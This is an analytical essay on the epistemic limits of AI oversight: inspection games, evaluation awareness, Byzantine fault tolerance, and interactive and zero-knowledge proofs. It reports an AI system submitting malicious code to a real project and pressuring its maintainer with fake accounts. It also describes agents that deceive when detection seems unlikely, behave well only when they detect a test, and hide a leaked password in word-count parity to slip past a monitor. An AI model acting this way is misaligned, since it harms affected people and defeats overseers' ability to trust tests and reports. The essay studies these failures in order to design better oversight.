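In the inspection game, where these payoffs were 1, 0 and −4, the critical rate is 1/5. Inspections found half of the flaws in the programs they covered, so the overseer reached that rate by inspecting 40% of programs, which matches the threshold found earlier. The agent's choice depends on what it believes the inspection rate to be, and that calculation assumed it knew the actual rate.

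The theorem assumes that the agent can only believe that the rate of checking is within a certain range, and that the true rate is above the critical rate, which makes deceiving a mistake.

| Range of rates the agent can believe | What can persist |
|---|---|
| All below the critical rate | Only deception |
| On both sides of it | Honesty is an equilibrium, but deception remains rationalizable |
| All above it | Only honesty |

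An agent in the inspection game might be unable to believe in a catch rate above 0.1. Even if the overseer inspects everything and catches half of all flaws, the agent's belief rises only to 0.1. It still expects planting a flaw to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so it keeps planting flaws.

An agent that can believe the detection rate is anything from 0.1 to 0.6 would learn the true rate by planting flaws, and then stop planting them. Once it stops, it gets no further evidence. A rate of 0.1 fits its experience as well as a rate of 0.5, so its good conduct depends on an unsupported belief. An overseer could supply the missing evidence by publishing its detection record, if the agent would believe it.

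In Xu and colleagues' formula, a larger penalty lowers the critical rate, so the formula does not quite support their conclusion that deception depends on the agent's possible beliefs rather than on the size of the penalty. If the agent lost 19 instead of 4 when caught, the critical rate would be 0.05. The agent limited to 0.1 would then value planting at 0.9 − 1.9 = −1 and stop planting.

They also ran an experiment on six AI systems, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. In each round, the system chose between an honest action worth 10 points and a deceptive one worth 100 points if it succeeded and −100 if it failed, which makes the critical rate 0.45. Instructions at the start set the system's beliefs about the risk, and the true rate varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the system could see the last ten outcomes. The researchers repeated every combination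 ten times.

| Risk suggested by the instructions | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Deceived almost every time, even as the true rate approached 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | Deceived less as the true rate rose, but often continued above 0.45 |
| 0.9 to 1 | Almost never deceived, even when the true rate was 0 |

The first and last rows match the theorem, but a system that did what its instructions implied, without weighing any risks, would have behaved the same way. The middle row is a weak test, since the theorem permits both actions there. Keeping the instructions fixed and raising the penalty would have been a stronger test. At −2,000 points for failure, the critical rate is about 0.04, so a system that really believed the risk was 0.1 should stop deceiving. The experiment also cannot show whether training gives AI systems rigid beliefs of this kind, because the beliefs came from the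 instructions.

An agent that recognises tests may believe that its risk of being caught is high in tests and low in real use. Raising the detection rate in tests would then not change how it behaves in real use.

### Do AI systems recognise tests?

AI systems can often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 systems to make this judgement and scored each by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The systems scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer systems did better than older ones from the same company. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

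A hint that is right nine times in ten has an AUROC of 0.9. The best system was therefore about as well informed as the agent in the calculation above, for which 100 tests gave only as much evidence as ten would have without the hint. Testing such a system would take an overseer a lot of effort but could still work.

However, an AUROC is an average, and the condition for screening concerns the real tasks that are easiest to recognise. Another result from Li and colleagues, which comes closer to measuring this, is that when six systems judged real coding sessions, their answers indicated a test about half the time. An overseer needs real work to pass for a test, and much of it apparently could. But the average may hide a minority of sessions that are unmistakably real, and more than one in five would be too many for an agent with R = 4.

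*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested systems could reliably tell from real ones. Whether an agent can recognise a test thus seems to depend on the test as well as the agent, and a result for one set-up may not hold for the next generation of systems.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

An agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined both recognition and mention in six systems whose internal workings researchers can inspect. A simple classifier applied to each system's internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet when the systems answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each system's responses showed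 no sign that it thought it was being tested. The internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

An overseer that searches transcripts for remarks about testing will therefore miss cases. But the classifier may partly be detecting differences in style between test prompts and ordinary conversations. The system also may not use the signal that researchers can read, so the signal is closer to knowledge in the external sense.

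Some AI systems often mention being tested. Li and colleagues cite the evaluator Apollo Research, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one system's alignment because the system spoke so often of being tested. Such remarks show that the agent has considered that it might be under test, but it might have behaved the same way if it hadn't.

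To find out whether a system's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers can change the internal signal for that belief and keep the task the same. Heidari and colleagues did this with four systems and found that pushing the signal towards "test" generally made them mention testing more. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes also altered safety-relevant behaviour. These results are the most direct evidence that some systems act differently because they believe they are in a test.

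An agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the system took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

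*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. It found that the system frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The system also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Systems from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

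If the attacks had depended on a belief that the targets were simulated, they should have stopped wherever the system believed the targets were real. But a direct question may put the agent in a different local state, so its answer may not reflect what it believed during the task. Either way, an overseer cannot simply treat the agent's reasoning as a record of what it believes. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation.

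An agent can also have good reason to believe that it is in a test when it is not. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Such incidents suggest a drawback to hiding which tasks are real. In Chen and colleagues' game, uncertainty about which tasks are real makes a misaligned agent more careful, because it cares only about real results. But an agent that thinks anything is permissible in a simulation may become less careful with real people if it thinks they might be simulated.

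Good results are ambiguous too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer systems behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement may come from better training or from the systems recognising the test. In a separate set of tests, AISI checked whether systems would continue sabotage attempts already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued them 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI advises caution because systems increasingly recognise evaluations. An overseer would see zero sabotage both from a system that never sabotages and from one that holds back only when it thinks it is being tested.

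## Stating a guarantee and showing when none is possible

Before relying on a protocol, an overseer should write down what they are supposed to know when it ends, then look for a run that would leave them without that knowledge.

### Five kinds of guarantee

Each formula in the table must be true at the end of every run. The letter x stands for something the overseer should not find out, such as whether a particular employee reported a problem.

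| Guarantee | Formula | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | ¬s → K_O ¬s | If the code is flawed, the overseer knows it |
| Certification | s → K_O s | If the code is sound, the overseer knows it |
| Conditional assurance | K_O(h → s) | The overseer knows that if the agent is honest, the code is sound |
| Probability threshold | accept → P_O(s) ≥ 0.95 | The overseer accepts code only if it is at least 95% sure that the code is sound |
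| Confidentiality | ¬K_O x ∧ ¬K_O ¬x | The overseer does not learn whether x is true |

The wary overseer got only conditional assurance from the word "sound", namely that if the agent is honest, the code is sound. This conditional is true even in df, where the agent is deceptive and the code is flawed, so it helps only an overseer that has some other reason to trust the agent.

The probability threshold measures the overseer's confidence, which differs from an inspection's error rate. Suppose an inspection passes all sound code and catches 95% of flawed code. If 80% of all code is sound, the overseer can be about 99% sure that code that passes is sound. If only 10% is sound, the same inspection makes the overseer only 69% sure. A designer therefore needs to know how much code is flawed to promise a level of confidence, but not to promise an error rate. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated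 Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) uses probabilities that are like error rates. It holds fixed everything an adversary controls and lets only the protocol's own coin flips vary.

A useless overseer can meet some guarantees. One that rejects everything meets the probability threshold, and one that never looks at anything reveals no secrets. A specification should therefore also require the overseer to be useful, for example by accepting most sound code.

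### When detection and certification come apart

If a protocol guarantees detection by the end of each run, and the overseer can tell when a run has ended, then the protocol also guarantees certification. Suppose a run ends with sound code. The overseer does not know that the code is flawed, because the code is not flawed. In any other run that ends with the overseer in the same local state, the overseer also does not know that the code is flawed, so by the detection guarantee the code in that run is sound too. The code is therefore sound in every run the overseer cannot rule out, which is what K_O s means. The same argument shows that guaranteed certification implies guaranteed detection.

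Without a deadline, a protocol can guarantee that the overseer eventually learns of any flaw in the code without guaranteeing that it ever learns the code is sound. Suppose every flaw eventually causes a crash, but there is no limit on how many uses that may take. The overseer will eventually see flawed code crash, but it will never know that sound code is sound, because however many uses pass without a crash, the next could still cause one.

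An overseer can also be able to certify sound code without being able to detect unsound code. Suppose the agent eventually finds a proof of soundness whenever its code is sound, and the overseer can check the proof. The overseer then eventually certifies all sound code, but while it is still waiting, it cannot tell whether the agent has yet to find a proof or no proof exists.

The two also differ when a protocol works only in some runs. For example, the inspection that may miss flaws can show that code is flawed but never that it is sound.

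### Why one run is not enough

Suppose a log shows that the agent called its code sound and that the code passed inspection. The overseer knew the code was sound if and only if no possible run lets flawed code pass inspection, which cannot be determined from the log alone. Two overseers could therefore have identical logs and identical code while only one of them knew the code was sound.

Pucella (2013), in *Knowledge and Security*, contrasts properties about knowledge with safety properties, which require that no run reaches a bad state. A checker can test a safety property, such as "the overseer never runs flawed code", by going through the possible runs one at a time. To check whether the overseer knows something, the checker has to compare each run with all the others.

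This matters when somebody changes a protocol. Removing runs cannot break a safety property, but it can break confidentiality. Pucella describes a protocol in which three cryptographers find out whether one of them has paid for dinner without learning who. Three reviewers could use it to tell an overseer whether one of them objects to a release, assuming that at most one does:

1. Each pair of reviewers flips a coin that only those two can see.
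2. Each reviewer compares its two coins and announces "same" or "different".
3. A reviewer that objects announces the opposite of what it saw.

If nobody objects, the number of "different" announcements is even, because each coin affects two reviewers. A single reversed announcement makes the number odd, so the overseer learns whether somebody objects.

The overseer does not learn who is objecting. Suppose reviewer 1 announces "different" and the other two announce "same". Reviewer 1 may be objecting, with all three coins alike. Reviewer 2 may be objecting, if the coin it shares with reviewer 1 differs from the other two. Or reviewer 3 may be objecting, if the coin it shares with reviewer 1 differs from the other two. The overseer hears the same announcements in all three runs.

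Now suppose the coins always land heads. Every remaining run was already possible with fair coins, but now only the objector announces "different", which reveals who objected. Removing runs can therefore destroy secrecy, whereas certification can fail when a run is added. For example, an overseer that learns of a new way to fake a test result may lose knowledge it previously appeared to have.

### Two runs that look the same

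Comparing runs can also refute a claim of certification. If a run with sound code and a run with flawed code leave the overseer in the same local state, then in both runs the overseer knows neither that the code is sound (K_O s) nor that it is flawed (K_O ¬s).

No decision rule avoids this problem, because a rule can use only what is in the overseer's local state, which is the same in both runs. A deterministic rule therefore accepts the code in both runs or in neither. A randomized rule accepts it with the same probability in both, a standard fact that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also use. So an overseer that accepts the sound code 95% of the time also accepts the flawed code 95% of the time.

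An overseer can inspect N programs perfectly and still not know whether the agent's next program will be sound. Suppose two agents are possible: one always writes sound code, and the other writes the same N programs and then plants a flaw in the next one. The overseer is in the same local state after testing either agent, so it does not know whether the next program will be sound. A longer test doesn't help, since for every N there is a possible agent that waits that long. The argument relies only on the definition of knowledge and the assumption that both agents are possible. It is not evidence that any real AI system waits like this.

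Hiding which task is real, as in Chen and colleagues' game, stops the agent from counting. But the agent could instead react to a particular input, such as a certain customer's name, and the overseer may not be able to test every input.

An overseer that picks test inputs at random from those that occur in real use can at least get a probabilistic guarantee. If the agent plants a flaw on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests miss every flaw about 5% of the time. If it plants a flaw on only 0.01% of inputs, they miss every flaw about 97% of the time. Both figures assume that the agent cannot recognise the tests.

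To do better, the overseer needs to observe something that differs between the good run and the bad one.

| Added access | Breaks the tie if | Leaves the tie if |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states during the test | The waiting agent's recorded activity differs from the good agent's | The recording misses the part that differs |
| Source code and weights | The two agents are different programs | They are the same program, and a later message from outside sets off the bad behaviour |
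| A second witness | The witness sees something that differs and reports it truthfully | The witness watches the same test |

An overseer who has the system's source code and weights may be unable to work out the answer, and so know it only in the information-theoretic sense of Halpern and Moses.

The case of the second witness involves what Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of p if p is true at every point where all its members have the same views as they do now, so the members could work out p by pooling what they have seen. If the overseer saw the test and a customer saw the agent's real output, together they may have distributed knowledge of a flaw that neither knows about alone. The overseer learns of the flaw only if the customer reports what it saw and the overseer has reason to trust the report.

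### What could become known

Logicians have suggested calling a sentence knowable if the overseer would know it after some true public announcement. In hs, both s and h are knowable, because a trusted auditor could announce them.

Some truths are not knowable in this sense. One is the Moore sentence "the code is flawed, and the overseer does not know it", because knowing the first half would make the second half false. No announcement, test or extra access can change this, although the overseer can come to know that the code is flawed.

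Knowability is a weak guarantee for oversight because its definition does not require that anyone can make the announcement. Honesty is knowable in hs, yet the overseer cannot learn it from the agent's statements or from inspecting its code. A useful guarantee must replace "some announcement" with "some message or observation that this protocol allows".

### When the overseer's own records may be false

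So far, we have assumed that the overseer is always right about what it has observed. Research on Byzantine faults in computer networks drops this assumption. A Byzantine agent is a party that may depart from its protocol in any way, including by lying. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which such an agent may also have false records, such as a memory of a message that nobody sent or an action that it never took.

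The parties are asynchronous, meaning they share no clock and any of them may be idle for any length of time. The network may delay, reorder or lose messages. At most f parties become faulty in a run, and a party counts as correct as long as it has not become faulty.

If f is at least 1, a party in this model can never know that an event really occurred, and it can never know that it is itself correct. The proof modifies one run to produce another. With the overseer as the party in question, it goes like this:

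1. Take any run up to some time t, and suppose the overseer's records show a passed test.
2. Construct a second run in which the overseer is faulty from the start. Replace everything it observed or did with a fake that leaves the same record.
3. Freeze all the other parties, so that they do nothing until time t.
4. Check that the protocol and its surroundings allow the second run. They do, because faulty parties can have any false records, parties can be idle for any length of time, and only one party is faulty.
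5. The overseer's records are the same in both runs. In the second run there was no test and the overseer is not correct, so in the first run it knows neither that the test took place nor that it is correct.

Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, compares the party in the second run to the philosophers' brain in a vat, whose experiences are all artificial. Even if nothing ever goes wrong in the first run, the party lacks the knowledge because a fault is possible.

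Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets (2020) prove in *The Persistence of False Memory* that the problem remains even when all parties have perfectly synchronised clocks. They also prove that when parties act in step but their messages may take any amount of time to arrive, a party cannot know whether another is correct or faulty. It can sometimes know that it is faulty itself, for instance if it has a record of an action that its protocol would never have prescribed at that point.

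The theorem concerns corrupted records, a different danger from a lying agent. It applies when the agent can rewrite the overseer's logs, because the logs could then show a thousand passed tests even if no test had run, and the overseer couldn't tell the difference from the logs.

Such an overseer can still act sensibly. Kuznets cites a principle due to Yoram Moses: if a party may act only when some condition is true, it has to know that the condition is true before it acts. An overseer that may deploy an agent only after a real test could therefore never deploy one. The remedy is to settle for a weaker condition:

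B_O φ = K_O(correct_O → φ)

In words, the overseer knows that if it is correct, then φ is true. Researchers in this field call this "belief." It is stricter than the sense used in earlier sections, because a correct party's beliefs of this kind are always true. An overseer that acts on them makes no mistake while it is correct, and no rule can control what a Byzantine overseer does.

### What a message conveys

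A message from a party that may be faulty conveys even less than belief. Kuznets and colleagues call what it conveys hope:

H_A φ = correct_A → B_A φ

This formula means that if A is correct, A believes φ. When A is faulty, the formula is true whatever φ is, so the message carries no information about φ. "Correct" is a higher standard than "honest". A reviewer that honestly overlooks a flaw and reports "sound" counts as faulty here, because it reported more than it knew.

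*A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Schlögl and Schmid, 2023) shows that a receiver can also come to believe a sender is faulty if the sender's message is one that no correct party would send in any run, such as a report that contradicts the sender's earlier account of its own history. It is not enough for the message to be false in the actual run. An agent with flawed code that says "sound" does not reveal that it is faulty, because a correct agent with sound code would say the same.

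To learn φ itself, the overseer needs confirmations from f + 1 different parties. At most f of them are faulty, so at least one is correct. That party believes φ, and a correct party's beliefs are true. With only f confirmations, all f senders could be faulty and φ could be false. Kuznets and colleagues describe the rule as folklore, and Kuznets derives it formally in the logic of knowledge and hope.

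The confirmations have to reach the overseer independently. Kuznets and colleagues give the example of two investigators who each send a report to a decision-maker through three aides, when up to two people may be compromised. Four aides deliver one version and two deliver another. Four confirmations would normally be more than enough, but these all come from the same two investigators, who could both be compromised. The decision-maker might still be able to rule this out if the protocol makes an honest aide with a compromised investigator behave differently from a compromised aide.

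Schlögl and Schmid prove that, for relayed messages, more than f chains of senders are enough if no party appears in two of them. Each party the receiver already believes to be faulty lowers this number by one, provided the receiver ignores chains that include that party.

### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers check the same code and at most one is faulty. A correct reviewer always reports the truth, and the overseer's own records are genuine.

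| Reports | If at most one reviewer is faulty | If the reviewers are copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Three "sound" | The code is sound | The code is sound if the copies are correct |
| Two "sound", one "flawed" | The code is sound and the dissenter is faulty | The copies are faulty, and the code may be either |
| One "sound", two "flawed" | The code is flawed and the dissenter is faulty | The copies are faulty, and the code may be either |
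| Three "flawed" | The code is flawed | The code is flawed if the copies are correct |

In the middle column, the overseer always learns whether the code is sound. If the reviewers disagree, it also learns that the two in the majority are not faulty, because at most one reviewer can be faulty and the dissenter must be that one. If they agree, it cannot tell whether one of them is faulty, since a faulty reviewer may still tell the truth.

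Two reviewers are enough to confirm that the code is sound, but only if they agree. With a third, the overseer gets two matching reports even if one reviewer tries to prevent it. In general, if there are up to f such reviewers, the overseer needs f + 1 matching reports to know whether the code is sound, and 2f + 1 reviewers ensure that it gets them.

The overseer can stop waiting if the first two of the three reports to arrive agree. If they disagree, one of those two reviewers is faulty, so the third reviewer is correct and its report will eventually arrive, provided the network does not lose it.

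The right-hand column assumes that the reviewers are three copies of one AI system, which are either all correct or all faulty. When all three say "sound", the overseer learns only that the code is sound if the copies are correct, which it could have learned from one copy.

Suppose three copies of an AI system act as reviewers, and each misses a flaw 10% of the time. All three miss it 0.1% of the time if their misses are independent, and 10% of the time if they always miss the same flaws. Real copies may fall somewhere in between. Running several copies can therefore catch flaws that one copy misses at random, but not flaws that they all consistently miss.

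To allow for this, the rule can be restated to say that a set of confirmations is enough exactly when the overseer can rule out that all the confirming reviewers are faulty. Suppose two reviewers are copies of one system, the third is a different system, and at most one of the two systems is faulty. If all three report "sound", the code is sound. If the two copies report "sound" and the other system reports "flawed", the overseer learns nothing about the code, despite the majority. Systems from different developers may also share blind spots, for example because their training data is similar, so the overseer needs evidence for any assumed limit on which systems can fail together.

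### Which assumptions an overseer could drop

The Byzantine model is deliberately pessimistic, and an overseer may be able to replace some of its assumptions with better ones.

The most useful assumption to drop is that the overseer's own records may be false. If the overseer keeps its records on a machine that the agent cannot reach, it may be reasonable to assume that they are genuine. The brain-in-a-vat argument then no longer applies, and the overseer's belief becomes knowledge. An overseer that lets the agent administer its logging system cannot assume that its records are genuine.

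A protocol can also set time limits. Kuznets and colleagues note that when messages arrive within a known time, parties can learn from not receiving one. If an agent must report flaws by a deadline, its silence conveys hope that it has found none, just as a message saying so would.

The overseer may also be able to rule out forged senders. In Rincon Galeana and Schmid (2023), *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, faulty parties cannot impersonate others, because every pair of parties has its own direct link. But a faulty party can still behave like a correct one, and an overseer worried about deception has to allow for this, because it is a form of deception.

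The limit f on the number of faulty parties is a different kind of assumption because it helps the overseer, so the danger is relying on it too readily. Van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues (2024) write in *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* that a system typically guarantees nothing once more than f parties are faulty. They develop a logic for the alternative of finding faulty parties, repairing them and returning them to service.

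Repair of this kind depends on detection, so it misses a faulty agent that imitates a correct one. Some systems avoid the problem by replacing every party's state at regular intervals, whether or not it seems faulty. An overseer could similarly restart all its agents from a trusted copy at regular intervals. This would help if an agent had become corrupted during use, but not if the fault came from its training and was already in the copy.

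### Guaranteeing joint action

Two overseers that have to cut off an agent at the same moment need common knowledge, like the two generals. Halpern and Moses prove this for the generals as follows. Suppose each general follows a fixed rule, and the rules guarantee that neither ever attacks alone. When A attacks, B attacks too. In any other run where A has the same history, A also attacks, so B must as well. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and B knows it for the same reason. Since this is true whenever they attack, each also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

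The two-run method shows why the two generals cannot succeed over an unreliable line. For any run in which they attack, there is another that is the same except that the last message to arrive is lost instead. The sender of that message cannot tell the two runs apart, so it attacks in both, and the other general has to attack as well. Repeating this argument removes the delivered messages one by one, until the generals attack in a run where no message arrives. This contradicts the assumption that they would not attack without communicating.

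*A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates this result in economic terms, as the claim that no mechanism can guarantee a coordinated attack. Paying the generals to cooperate would not help, because they already want to.

They can succeed if they accept a small risk of acting alone. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse a method by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch that takes a fixed number of rounds, R. Applied to two overseers that are both ready to cut off an agent, it works roughly as follows:

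1. One overseer picks a secret number from 1 to R at random and includes it in all its messages.
2. In each round, both overseers send each other everything they know. Each keeps track of its level, which measures how far it has got up the ladder of "both are ready", "the other knows that both are ready" and so on.
3. After R rounds, an overseer acts if it knows the secret number and its level is at least that high.

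Lost messages can hold back both levels, but the levels never differ by more than one, so the overseers disagree for at most one value of the secret number, which has probability 1/R. With 100 rounds, the risk that only one of them acts is at most 1%. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can do better in the same number of rounds, and that the levels correspond exactly to levels of knowledge about knowledge.

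The method assumes that whoever interferes with the line cannot read the messages. An agent that could read the secret number would know when to cut the line so that only one overseer acted.

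## Overseers with limited computing power

By the definition of K, anyone who sees the number 8,633 knows that its prime factors are 89 and 97, because the number and its factors are the same in every world they cannot rule out. This also holds for a number too long for anyone to factor. *Relative Knowledge and Belief* (Fischer and Zuck, 1987) uses factoring as an example and calls this kind of knowledge implicit.

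Logicians call the general problem logical omniscience, because a party in an epistemic model knows everything that follows from what it knows. The code example avoided this by giving the overseer only a coarse view of the file. A real overseer can read the code and run tests on it, and will find some flaws and miss others, so it knows more than it would in a model with the coarse view but less than it would in a model with the full text.

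### Where implicit knowledge misleads

Suppose an agent writes sound code unless its instructions contain a certain password of 20 random letters. The overseer has a full copy of the agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights also determine the password, so the overseer implicitly knows it. But if the overseer can find it only by trying every possibility, the search could take about 600 billion years at a billion tries per second. Likewise, an overseer with a million-line transcript implicitly knows about every contradiction in it, including those the overseer will never find.

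A detection guarantee written with K is therefore too easy to meet, while a confidentiality guarantee written with K is too hard to meet. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) gives the example of an eavesdropper that intercepts an encrypted message. The eavesdropper implicitly knows that it has received the secret inside, even without the key, so by this standard encryption does not keep anything secret.

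Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, trace the difficulty to the situations logicians had in mind, in which the parties have unlimited computing power but lack information about some private event, such as a coin toss that only others saw. An overseer with a copy of an agent's weights is more like a physicist, who has limited computing power and studies something in full view.

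### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern and Pucella use a notion from *Reasoning About Knowledge* that takes computing power into account. Each party has an algorithm for working out what it knows. The overseer's algorithm, A_O, takes a sentence φ and the overseer's local state ℓ, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The overseer then has algorithmic knowledge of φ, written X_O φ, under this condition:

X_O φ is true exactly when A_O(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

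"No" means that the overseer does not know φ, not that φ is false. "?" means that the algorithm lacked the resources to answer.

Nothing so far prevents an algorithm from returning "Yes" to every sentence. An algorithm is reliable if it returns "Yes" only when K_O φ is true and "No" only when K_O φ is false. (Halpern and Pucella call this "sound", which here would be easy to confuse with sound code.)

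Suppose the overseer has the full code and runs 1,000 tests on it. Its algorithm returns "Yes" to "the code is flawed" if any test fails, and otherwise returns "?". The algorithm is reliable if sound code never fails a test. If it also returns "Yes" to "the code is sound" whenever all the tests pass, it is reliable only if the tests catch every flaw. If they miss some flaw, X_O s can be true when the code is flawed, which is impossible for K_O s.

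A reliable algorithm can only establish what the overseer implicitly knows, so the impossibility results of the previous section also apply to overseers with limited computing power. Positive results do not necessarily apply to them, because a proof that K_O s holds at the end of a protocol shows that the overseer has enough information to establish s, but the overseer may have no practical way to do so.

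### Choosing an algorithm for the adversary

Halpern and Pucella use these algorithms to describe attackers. Security research usually assumes that an attacker can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it already has, but cannot break the encryption in any other way. Halpern and Pucella show how this assumption can fail with a contrived protocol called Duck-Duck-Goose, in which someone sends a secret key over an open line one bit at a time. An eavesdropper who hears every bit has the key, but some descriptions of the eavesdropper don't imply this.

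| Description of the eavesdropper | When it has the key |
|---|---|
| Implicit knowledge | Once it has heard all the bits |
| The usual attacker | Never, because it treats the bits as separate messages |
| The usual attacker, but able to join bits into keys | As soon as it has heard one 0 and one 1, along with every other possible key |
| An algorithm that uses the rules of this protocol | Once it has heard all the bits |

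Implicit knowledge gives the right answer here, but it would also let the eavesdropper break any encryption. The last description gives the right answer without letting the eavesdropper do that, because it adds only the ability to recognise a key sent in this way.

An overseer's monitoring can fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent leaks a password by encoding it in whether each message has an odd or even number of words. A monitor that searches the messages for the password finds nothing, although they contain all the information needed to reconstruct it. To catch the leak, the overseer needs an algorithm that checks for this kind of code.

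The other example, based on work by Gavin Lowe, is an attacker that guesses passwords. A server sends a user a random number, and the user proves its identity by returning the number encrypted with its password. An eavesdropper that has seen both messages can encrypt the number with one guess after another until the result matches the user's reply. It can do this offline, so the server receives no failed attempts. The attacker usually assumed in security proofs cannot guess, so a proof of security against it would not rule out this attack.

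An overseer rarely knows exactly what an agent can work out. Halpern and Pucella suggest modeling this uncertainty by including the runs of the protocol under every algorithm in some class, such as all those that run in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the standard theoretical meaning of "efficient". A guarantee then has to hold whichever algorithm in the class the agent uses.

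### Interactive proofs

An overseer that cannot work something out itself may be able to check an answer from a stronger party it does not trust. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim. They compare an ordinary written proof to one in a book, and an interactive proof to one a lecturer explains in class while taking questions. The prover can have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has to be efficient and can make random choices. In an oversight protocol, the agent would usually be the prover and the overseer the verifier.

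An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol convinces the verifier with probability close to 1.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with very small probability, whatever it does.

Soundness holds however the prover lies, so the verifier does not need to know anything about the prover's motives and only has to trust its own random coin tosses. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991) point out in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that this randomness is essential. Without it, the prover could predict every question and write down all the answers in advance, so an interactive proof could establish only what a written proof could.

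The two conditions apply differently to true and false claims. A protocol that can prove two things equivalent may offer no way to prove that two things are different, and so provide certification without detection, in the terms of the previous section.

### A proof that two graphs match

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. For example, G0 joins 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, while G1 joins 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. The prover knows a renaming f that turns G0 into G1, and it wants to show that the graphs are isomorphic without revealing f. Goldreich and colleagues prove that this is possible. Each round of the protocol goes as follows:

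1. The prover picks a random renaming h, applies it to G1 and sends the resulting graph, H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for a renaming that turns either G0 or G1 into H.
3. If the verifier asked about G1, the prover sends h. If it asked about G0, the prover sends the combined effect of f and then h.
4. The verifier applies this renaming to the graph it asked about and checks that the result is H.

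In one possible round, H joins 3–4, 4–1 and 1–2:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, from G0 to G1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| h, from G1 to H | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| f then h, from G0 to H | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The verifier sees either the second row or the third, but never both for the same h. If it saw both, it could apply the third row and then undo the second, which would leave f. The prover therefore has to pick a new h in every round. With four points, anyone could find f by hand, so the protocol is useful only for graphs too large for the verifier to find f.

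If the graphs are not isomorphic, H cannot be isomorphic to both, so at least one of the verifier's two possible questions has no correct answer. The prover must commit to H before it learns which question the verifier will ask, so it passes a round with probability at most 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

As with inspections, this error rate differs from the chance that an accepted claim is false. If only one claim in a hundred is true and every false claim comes from a prover that cheats as well as possible, about one in 10,000 claims accepted after twenty rounds is false.

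The concept of implicit knowledge cannot explain what the verifier has gained. Whether the two graphs are isomorphic follows from the graphs themselves, so the verifier implicitly knew that they were isomorphic before the first round. It also implicitly knew a renaming that turns one into the other, which the prover wanted to hide from it.

### Zero knowledge and the simulator

Goldwasser and colleagues measure the knowledge a conversation conveys by asking whether the listener could have produced it alone. In their example, a reporter is deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could produce the same conversations with the same probabilities at a typewriter, there is no point in calling. A string of random bits likewise contains information but no knowledge, because anyone can produce one by tossing coins.

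A proof is zero knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, there is an efficient program, called a simulator, that can produce conversations like those between the verifier and the prover without the prover's help. The simulator receives only the claim, which has to be true, and can use the verifier's program. The definition covers verifiers that break the rules. In an early example from the 1985 paper, the verifier creates numbers of two kinds and the prover tells it which kind each number is. A verifier that follows the rules already knows the answers, but one that sends numbers it got another way may receive answers it could not have computed.

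For the graph protocol, the simulator guesses the question before it makes H:

1. Pick G0 or G1 at random and apply a random renaming to it. Call the result H.
2. Give H to the verifier's program and see which graph it asks about.
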